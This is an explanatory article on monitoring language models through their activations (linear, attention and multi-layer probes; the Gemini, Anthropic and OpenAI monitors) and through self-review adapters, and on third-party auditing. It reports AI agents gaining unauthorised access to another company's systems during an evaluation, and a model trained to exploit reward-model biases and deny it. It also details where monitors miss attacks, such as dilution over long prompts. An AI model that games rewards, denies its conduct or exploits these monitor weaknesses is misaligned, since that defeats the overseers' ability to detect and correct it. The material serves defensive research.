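# Self-monitoring from a model's own activations and third-party auditing of deployed models

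## Who can see inside a deployed model

A large language model takes in text and computes what text should come next, one small piece at a time. This takes billions of multiplications. The numbers the model computes at each layer for each piece of text are called its activations, and they can contain information that doesn't appear in the finished text. Self-monitoring means checking a model with a monitor that reads those activations, or with one that engineers have built from the model's own weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Third-party auditing means that an assessor independent of the developer tests the developer's claims about the model.

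Self-monitoring and third-party auditing both depend on access to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text and receive text back. Anyone who wants to read these models' activations needs the weights or permission from the company that holds them. The developer can therefore check its own models in ways that outsiders can't repeat without its permission.

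### One message, step by step

Suppose a travel company has built a support assistant on a closed model, and a traveller types "Is my deposit refundable?"

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The question here might become six tokens, with "refund" and "able" as separate tokens. The model receives the question as part of a longer input. According to OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching, this input begins with OpenAI's own hidden system message, followed by descriptions of any tools the model may call, the customer company's instructions, and the conversation so far. The developer can read all of this, and the travel company can read everything except the hidden message. An outside auditor who only buys API access can read the same parts as the travel company, but only for the auditor's own test questions. The auditor can't see the traveller's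 real conversation unless one of the two companies shares it.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers, usually dozens of them. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a further step transforms each token's list on its own. The lists that come out of the layers are the activations. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per list computes about 655,000 of these numbers for a single token, whereas the output token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Most of the numbers may be of no use to a monitor, but they still give it far more to examine than the output does.

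Only the developer can read a deployed model's activations, and it must have prepared to do so. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence left by an AI incident by how quickly it decays, and places activations among the fastest. The machine may overwrite them within a request or between requests, and recovering them usually takes instruments installed before the incident. If the developer recorded the activations during the run that produced the reply, it has the originals. If it saved only the transcript, it can recompute them by running the transcript through the same version of the model again, which is called a replay. The travel company and the auditor can neither record the activations nor run a replay.

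For every token, each attention step computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the step compares that token's query (another such list) with every earlier key, and mixes in more of an earlier token's value the more closely its key matches. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. OpenAI also reuses this cache across requests that open with the same text. It keeps the cache for at least 30 minutes for GPT-5.6 and later models, or at least 12 hours at a higher price. The cache stays on OpenAI's machines, and the customer sees only how many prompt tokens came from it, such as 1,920 of 2,006 in a sample response in OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*.

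After the last layer the model assigns a raw score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there were only three candidates for the first word of the reply: "Yes" with a score of 2, "No" with 1 and "It" with 0. Their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the logarithms of these, called log-probabilities, would be −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Log-probabilities preserve the order of the raw scores and the gaps between them, so they show how close the assistant came to telling the traveller "No", which can't be seen from the word "Yes" on the screen.

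The developer can see the model's scores for every possible next token. Some providers give customers the top few, and the number varies by provider. This limit matters for methods such as the one in *Diff Mining* (2026), which finds what additional training has changed in a model by comparing its ranking of next tokens with the original model's. The method needs only ranks, so log-probabilities are enough, but it is hard to apply when an API returns just the top five tokens and the two models' lists barely overlap.

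OpenAI's customers have lost some access to log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users report errors such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". They did get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the requests they describe in detail had reasoning switched off. This evidence comes from customers' experiments rather than a policy statement. But OpenAI states in its guide to reasoning models that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject requests to switch reasoning off. If the old restriction also applies to those models, their customers cannot get log-probabilities.

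Finally, the server draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the whole pass again for the next token. A reasoning model first produces reasoning tokens, its chain of thought, and then the reply. OpenAI bills customers for the reasoning tokens and reports their number, but withholds their text. If a customer needs to carry the reasoning over into a later call without storing it at OpenAI, the API returns it encrypted. Nothing technical requires OpenAI to withhold the text of its closed models' reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that anyone who runs the company's open-weight gpt-oss models gets the raw chain of thought. Developers of closed models sometimes agree to give it to outside evaluators too.

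### Four kinds of access

Researchers classify access to a model with terms borrowed from software testing: black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses these terms and adds a fourth, outside-the-box access, for everything an auditor might learn about a model without running it or inspecting its internals.

| Access | What the holder can inspect | Who typically holds it |
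|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs, for inputs of the holder's choosing | Companies using the API, outside researchers, many outside evaluators |
| Grey-box | Outputs and some intermediate values, such as log-probabilities | Some API customers, some outside evaluators |
| White-box | Activations, weights and architecture | The developer's own staff |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, code, logs and staff | The developer, and others as far as contract or law lets them in |

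Outside-the-box access and white-box access are independent. An auditor may interview staff and read training records without seeing any activations, or work with activations without knowing anything about the training data.

Writers disagree about the middle of the table. Casper and colleagues count a limited view of activations as grey-box access, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead use "grey-box" for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that deploys someone else's model. In their scheme, the travel company is a grey-box investigator. It knows its own product thoroughly but can observe only the replies of the model inside it.

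They also differ over what access each party has. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) say that trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access and regulators have grey-box or white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the regulator as the standard black-box case, someone who arrives after the harm and must ask for everything. Part of the difference is terminology, because the tasks that Vadlamani and colleagues list for third-party auditors include reading documentation and evaluation protocols, which counts as outside-the-box access. The evidence on what evaluators get in practice favours the more pessimistic view. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, developers had given outside auditors black-box access and limited documentation. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still describe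 evaluators as often confined to black-box access, though sometimes with the chain of thought. Whether that is enough for a sound audit is disputed.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show why it matters who can see inside a deployed model. A financial firm's assistant, built on another company's model, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can trace the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The firm can establish that a suspicious document in its database does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that its policy checks ran as configured. The regulator can show that the harm was systematic, but cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in what the firm supplied to it, and by then the provider has updated the model.

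### Monitors and audits

A monitor runs on every interaction, so it has to use little compute. If it is meant to stop harmful replies or dangerous tool calls, it also has to be fast enough to detect the problem before the reply is sent or the call executes. A typical example is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. The operator of a monitor does not have to convince anyone else that it works.

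An audit tests a claim at intervals, for people who do not trust whoever made it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe it as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. In principle, auditors can work slowly, but Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

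Some researchers draw the line between monitoring and auditing elsewhere. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing to be a continuous statistical check on a system in use, which is close to monitoring. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place auditing before deployment and leave what happens after an incident to forensics. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic deep assessments with reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. They argue that a change in the system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Under all three proposals, auditing still differs from monitoring in that it informs outsiders rather than the system's operator.

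An auditor can also test a monitor, for example by trying to check a developer's claim that it catches nine in ten attempts to extract instructions for a weapon.

### Two kinds of independence

"Independent check" can mean that the monitor is independent of the model, or that the assessor is independent of the developer.

A monitor is independent of the model when it does not share the model's weights. If training has left a model unable to recognise a certain kind of fraud, a second copy asked to review a reply involving that fraud will probably let it through, because the copy has the same flaw. A probe's dependence on the model is less obvious. The probe has a few new weights of its own, but its only input is the model's activations, so it cannot detect fraud if nothing in them corresponds to fraud. A separately trained model that reads the transcript avoids this problem, although models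 trained on similar data may still share blind spots. It also misses anything the text does not show, and somebody has to check it too, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out.

An assessor is independent of the developer when the developer does not control what the assessor looks for or reports. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest inside a developer: the same company competes on capability and speed and decides when its own product is too risky to release, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Hiring an outside auditor does not remove this conflict by itself, since the company being audited usually pays. Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

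Oversight can be independent of the model or of the developer without being independent of both. If a developer has a rival's model read its transcripts, the monitor is independent of the model, but the developer is still checking its own work. If an outside auditor runs the developer's probe on the developer's servers, the auditor is independent of the developer but relies on the model's own activations. Self-monitoring at a closed-model company has neither kind of independence. It may be the best-informed check on the model, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for the results.

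### Measuring how well a monitor works

Claims about monitors rest on a few standard measures. Suppose a monitor gives each of ten replies a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Four of the replies are bad and score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The other six are harmless and score 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every reply that scores above it. The detection rate is the share of bad replies flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless replies flagged.

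| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

A detection rate quoted without its false positive rate says very little, since a monitor that flags everything detects everything.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Four bad and six harmless replies make 24 pairs. The bad replies at 0.95 and 0.80 each score higher than all six harmless ones, the one at 0.60 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than three. The bad reply therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

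A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be hard to use, because AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. For example, a service might send a million replies a day, 100 of them bad, and use a monitor that detects 75% of bad replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Each day the monitor would catch 75 bad replies and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 134 would be genuine. An auditor who runs the same monitor over 200 harmless test conversations should expect two false alarms, and can read both conversations.

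## Probes that read activations as the model runs

A simple kind of probe, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published designs for the probes that guard their models, and both modify a few parts of the linear probe.

### Building a linear probe

Anyone building a probe must first choose a layer to read. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on different layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers. They used part of their examples for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then slowly fell, so they chose layer 31.

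The next step is to collect labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes interactions, conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and then write messages to fit them, in four languages and several tones and lengths. The first batches relied too heavily on particular words, and a probe trained on them might have learned mostly to detect those words. The researchers therefore removed examples that a simple word count could classify. They also removed ambiguous examples.

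Training then fits this formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at the chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight. Adding b gives a total, which sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts into a number between 0 and 1. For example, with three activations h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = −0.2, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives p = 0.65.

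If the example's label is "high-stakes", the training loss is −ln(0.65) = 0.43. If the label is "low-stakes", the loss is −ln(0.35) = 1.05. The training procedure adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the average loss over the examples, and does not change the monitored model's weights. In Llama-3.3-70B each token has 8,192 activations per layer, so a linear probe has 8,193 adjustable numbers, while the model has 70 billion.

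The formula gives one score per token, but the label applies to the whole conversation, so the builder also needs a rule for pooling the scores. Two versions of a 1,000-token conversation might both have a raw score (the total before the sigmoid) of −2 on almost every token. In the first, ten neighbouring tokens about something dangerous score 4. In the second, a single token scores 4 for no good reason.

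| Pooling rule | Result with ten dangerous tokens | Result with one stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Highest single token | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highest mean of any ten neighbouring tokens | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The mean score hardly changes when the dangerous passage appears, and the maximum triggers the same alarm for a stray token as for the passage. The rolling mean separates the two cases, but only because the passage is as long as the window. No rule is best for every property. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from rules that use every token, including the plain mean, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context.

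Finally, the builder uses examples not used in training to set a threshold, based on how much harm each kind of error does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate cybersecurity question. Attacks are rare, so a probe that often interrupted ordinary users would do more harm than one that missed some attacks.

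### Attention, more layers and curved boundaries

A linear probe has a single list of weights, which has to settle both how suspicious a token is and how much the token should count. An attention probe has two. One list, q, determines each token's share of the total, and the other, v, gives the token's score:

f = Σ_j exp(q·h_j) (v·h_j) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j)

The sums run over all tokens j in the conversation. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, the words "money" and "launder" each get a high score and a large share, so together they push the conversation over the threshold. Builders often use several such pairs of lists, called heads, and add their results.

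An attention probe can still fail on long texts. If each of the ten dangerous tokens above gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, the pooled result falls from 0.89 in a conversation of 100 tokens to 0.27 in one of 1,000, because the 990 ordinary tokens together outweigh the ten dangerous ones.

A multi-layer probe joins the activations from several layers into one longer list and fits its weights to that list. Its builder doesn't have to choose a single layer, and the probe can combine information that appears at different depths. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) gives some evidence of this benefit, using very small probes that are each a short logical rule over a few features of the activations. Rules of up to five logical operations that read only the last token at one layer were 7.64 percentage points less accurate than a much larger probe with the same restriction. Letting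 the rules read every layer and token closed most of the gap. Reading more layers and tokens adds computation and memory use to each request.

Both kinds of probe score each activation separately and add up the scores. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) add terms for products of two or more activations, so that the probe can also respond to combinations. They train the terms one order at a time. In use, the probe computes the linear part first and stops there if the result is clear, so it computes the higher-order terms only for ambiguous prompts. On some models and some categories of harmful prompt, the added terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe.

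### The first comparison with text-reading monitors

McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probes on six datasets that differed from the synthetic training data, including medical records, mental-health posts and conversations with tool calls. The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91. They performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that read the same text, while using about a millionth of the computation. The two largest models tested, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, outperformed the probes.

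The probes are somewhat weaker than their AUROC suggests. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is accurate enough to be the only monitor if every false alarm affects a user, and they recommend probes as a first filter. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. Human annotators mostly agreed with its labels, though, and sometimes agreed with GPT-4o more than with each other.

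### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained a probe to detect cyberattack requests, which is harder than detecting high-stakes topics because a legitimate security engineer and an attacker can ask for nearly the same thing. The probe reads activations from the prompt only, at a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. The researchers used just 3,175 training examples, all short.

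However, Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and users paste in whole codebases. Kramár and colleagues therefore built long test prompts by surrounding ordinary and harmful requests with large amounts of code. The table gives the error rates of several probes and, for comparison, of Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the text. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, some of which are not in the table.

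| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
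| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

The first two rows show the dilution problem at full scale. A short harmful request among several hundred thousand tokens of code has almost no effect on an average, even a weighted one. The MultiMax probe avoids this by taking only the highest-scoring token for each head, but in a million tokens there are many chances for a stray high score, and the probe flags one harmless long prompt in 13. The rolling attention probe computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for further work.

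Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it was 22 times as expensive because their activations don't fit in the training hardware's memory. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. It found designs similar to MultiMax, and the best had about the same weighted error as the rolling attention probe.

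The selected probe does worse than Flash on some tests and better on others. It misses 26% of attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash. However, it flags 7% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 14% for Flash. It also costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The margins of error are wide, so small differences in the table mean little.

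Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Flash. The system passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone. It could also outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. These results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products, but the error rates come from test sets rather than live traffic.

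### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads all the model's layers and scores the reply as the model writes it, so the system can cut off a harmful answer partway.

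Scoring a reply in real time complicates training. The labels apply to whole exchanges, and an exchange that ends in weapons instructions may open with the same words as a harmless chemistry lesson. Ordinary training would push the score of that shared opening up in one case and down in the other, leaving it near 0.5 even though the opening is harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each token's loss by the exponential of its score. Low-scoring tokens then add little to the loss, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with little penalty as long as its score rises once the content turns dangerous. The loss heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange, which suits a system where one alarm ends the reply.

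They also average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that a single token's score can't stop a reply. In use, they instead keep a running average, which mixes each new score into the previous average and needs only one stored number per conversation.

The probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. It nearly matched a text classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers, whose mistakes overlapped more.

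In the production system, the probe screens every exchange, and the Haiku classifier reads only those that score above a threshold. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month starting 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version in which a Haiku-sized classifier read every exchange in full.

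Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of the system. The observed rate is much lower for the new system, but it's based on a single discovery. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the new system takes less compute to run is much stronger than the evidence that it's harder to break.

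### OpenAI's multistage monitor

Google DeepMind and Anthropic aim their probes mainly at users who misuse a model. OpenAI also monitors the model's own conduct, and it expanded this work after its agents compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes activation classifiers that run at every token the model produces. They pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more thorough and more expensive than the last. The investigators examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for behaviour such as data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

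OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If a critical security boundary appears to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which OpenAI suspected had critical cyber capabilities, the requirement extends to every use with tools.

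OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research. OpenAI has since extended similar monitoring to all tool-using customer traffic on GPT-6 Astra. In that model's system card, OpenAI mentions a "significant compute cost" for this but gives no percentage.

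OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the monitor may stop legitimate work by mistake. Users of ChatGPT or of Codex, the company's coding agent, may then have to review the action before the task continues, while a task that runs through the API stops. According to the same post, OpenAI had already added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's defences against cyber misuse. Neither post gives detection or false positive rates for any of these classifiers, so outsiders can compare OpenAI's monitor with the other two on cost but not on accuracy.

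### What a two-stage monitor costs

All three companies use a cheap first stage to decide what an expensive second stage should read. The cost of such a monitor follows a short formula:

cost per interaction = probe cost + share flagged × reviewer cost

The figures that McKenzie and colleagues give for Llama models allow a worked example. Assume an interaction of 1,000 tokens on the 70-billion-weight model. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the interaction takes 140 trillion operations. An attention probe takes about 16,000 operations per token, or 16 million in total. A reviewer with 8 billion weights that reads the whole interaction once takes 16 trillion. If the probe flags 5.5% of interactions, as Anthropic's does, the average cost is

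16 million + 0.055 × 16 trillion ≈ 0.88 trillion operations

This takes about one-eighteenth of the computation needed for the reviewer to read everything, and it adds 0.6% to the computation of running the model. The probe accounts for about one part in 54,000 of the total. The total depends mainly on how much the probe flags and how large the reviewer is, as the next table shows. Each figure is the monitor's computation as a percentage of the monitored model's.

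| Share flagged | Reviewer with 8 billion weights | Reviewer with 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5.5% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 100% (no probe) | 11.4% | 100% |

OpenAI's 20% overhead therefore probably comes from its investigators rather than its activation classifiers. A reviewer as large as the monitored model would add that much computation if it read a fifth of all activity once. So would investigators that looked at 5.5% of activity and used 3.6 times the original computation on each case. OpenAI hasn't published the share of activity it escalates. Anthropic's overhead appears to be far lower. Its first system of this kind added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, and its new one uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation. If the first system and the previous generation had similar overheads, the new one adds less than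 1%.

The first stage affects accuracy as well as cost. In the earlier example of a service with a million replies a day, 100 of them bad, a reviewer that detects 90% of bad replies at a false positive rate of 1% would, on its own, catch 90 and raise 9,999 false alarms. If a probe first narrowed these to 55,000 replies, including 95 of the bad ones, the reviewer would catch about 86 and raise about 550 false alarms. The operator would lose four or five detections and avoid more than 9,000 false alarms. This assumes that the reviewer misjudges harmless replies flagged by the probe no more often than other harmless replies. It probably misjudges them more often, because a harmless reply that one monitor wrongly flags is often flagged by another.

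The calculation also assumes that the activations already exist, as they do for whoever is running the model, because the model computes them to produce its reply. An outsider who holds the weights and a saved transcript would first have to replay the conversation, which takes 140 trillion operations, and then run the probe, which takes 16 million. Having the small reviewer read every transcript would take a little over a ninth of the compute. The probe therefore needs less compute than any other monitor when the operator runs it, but is among the most demanding for an outsider. Even the developer loses most of the saving if it keeps only transcripts and wants to apply a new probe to last month's traffic.

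### Labels and unfamiliar data

A probe detects only the property that its examples illustrate. A developer that wants to detect fraud, data theft and weapons advice needs labelled examples of all three, and it will have no probe for a harm that nobody thought of. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of their small logical probes alongside a model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput. Collecting a thousand sets of good labels would be far more work than running the probes, and an update to the model can put the probes out of date.

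Performance also tends to drop on data unlike the training examples, and it's hard to predict where. On the mental-health posts, nearly all the text-reading monitors that McKenzie and colleagues tested did better than their probes, and the researchers don't know why. They also found that a single word could make a probe misclassify a text. One probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency".

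Some of this can be repaired with little data. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would operate noticeably improved its results, and with more examples it outperformed the best text-reading monitor. But only someone who has seen real traffic can supply such examples, and for rare harms there may not be 32 of them. People who try to evade a probe sometimes succeed, which is one reason McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

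## Using the model itself to review its replies and describe its activations

A probe produces a score without an explanation, and it needs new labelled examples for every new kind of harm. Language models can write explanations and follow instructions on unfamiliar topics, so several research groups have tried using the monitored model as its own monitor. Some train it to review its replies, and others train a copy of it to describe its activations in ordinary language.

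### A second persona behind a switch

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, add a reviewer to a model without changing how the model replies. The reviewer is an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained with a method called LoRA. Where the model multiplies its input x by a large table of weights W, the adapter adds a smaller calculation:

y = Wx + s·BAx

The switch s is 0 or 1. When it is 0, the adapter adds nothing and the original model runs unchanged. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights. A and B are narrow tables, and at a width of 32 they hold about 524,000 weights in total, less than 1% of the number in W.

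Suppose the travel company's assistant, running with the adapter off, has just told the traveller that the deposit is refundable. Software then replaces the marker that ends the assistant's turn with a special token, switches the adapter on and adds an instruction. The instruction can be in the persona's own voice ("I should honestly review if I did anything wrong") or can imitate a user who announces an investigation. The model reviews the reply and ends its review with PASS or FAIL. The software then removes the review from the conversation so it can't affect the assistant's later replies.

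The training data is hard to produce because somebody has to write the reviews that the persona learns to imitate. If the writer sees only the replies, the persona will learn to guess what an outside reader would think. Dietz and colleagues therefore give the writer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, information that an outside reader lacks. Sonnet invents a task, such as giving feedback on a user's essay, and two system prompts for it, one neutral and one that tells the model to avoid upsetting the user. Sonnet then compares the replies, with each one matched to its prompt. If the model praises a weak essay only under the second prompt, the praise probably came from the prompt and not from the model's assessment of the essay, a difference that someone reading only the praise couldn't detect.

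Sonnet also discards examples whose fault is obvious from the text, since any reader could catch those, and examples in which the model probably had no information that anything was wrong. The final set has 28,321 examples from six models, on 11 topics including flattery, hidden attempts to gain influence, and made-up statistics.

### The test on a model trained to deny

Dietz and colleagues ran their main test on a public replication of a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately corrupted. The replication is a Llama-3.3-70B model trained on documents about invented biases in reward models, the models that score replies during training. One supposed bias favours chocolate in recipes, and another favours giving a country's population in brackets. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and to deny doing so when asked. Because the biases are fictional, an outside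 reader has no particular reason to object to chocolate in a recipe.

Half of the test replies exploited a bias and half were clean. The table gives the results, including those for two "masked" variants of the persona, explained below.

| Reviewer | Exploiting replies flagged | Clean replies passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted model, no adapter | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B reading the text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
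| Persona trained on ordinary Llama's replies | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Persona trained on the corrupted model's replies | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Masked persona, ordinary Llama's replies | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Masked persona, corrupted model's replies | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The 0% is by design, since Anthropic trained the model until it stopped admitting anything. The gap between 46.1% and 96.6% is more interesting, but it overstates what self-review adds, because the ordinary Llama had neither information about the invented biases nor training as a reviewer. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary Llama on the same reviews and then give it the corrupted model's replies.

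The written reviews are better evidence that the persona has information an outside reader lacks. In them, the persona often names the exact bias that a reply exploited, and sometimes the fictional Oxford study that the corrupted model had learned about, although neither appears in the persona's training examples. The persona could also list some of the biases when the researchers switched it on in an empty conversation, where it had no reply to examine and must have drawn on the weights.

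Dietz and colleagues also tried to estimate how much the persona relies on the model's own reasoning and how much on surface clues. They swapped system prompts so that a reply no longer matched the prompt above it. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model reviewing Gemma's replies, and by 4.5 points for a Gemma model trained on replies from Qwen, whose reasoning it can't have had access to. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's own reasoning and call the estimate approximate. By this estimate, the persona relies on surface clues about as much as on the model's own reasoning.

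There are other reasons for caution. The researchers trained each configuration only once, because a model of this size is expensive to train, and most of their figures come from this one corrupted model. They tried two to four instructions for each configuration and reported the best. The best persona would also raise about 47,000 false alarms a day at the earlier example's volume of a million daily replies, far too many for a monitor on its own. It could still serve as a second stage behind a probe or as an auditor's tool.

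In a separate test on Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, the persona did better than a linear probe. On topics both had trained on, the persona was 93.9% accurate and the probe 88.2%. On topics neither had trained on, the figures were 90.6% and 81.0%, so the probe made about twice as many errors. The test did not include the more elaborate probe designs that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use.

### Why the masked version matters

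When the persona starts its review, the model has already processed the conversation with the adapter off. The simplest way to run the persona is to process the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which slightly changes the activations for every token, including those of the reply under review.

The masked version leaves the adapter off for everything before the special token, so the persona reads the unaltered keys and values that the model computed while replying and can reuse the KV cache. Average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data, although Dietz and colleagues had expected masking to make the reviews more accurate. The masked persona trained on the corrupted model's own replies caught as many bad replies as the best variant, but it also flagged 22% of the clean ones.

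One possible reason is that the mask restricts what the adapter can learn. An adapter that is on throughout can change the keys of the reply's tokens so that later tokens attend more to a suspicious passage, but with the mask, those keys are already fixed when the adapter comes on. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the original activations are useless. Showing that would take controlled tests.

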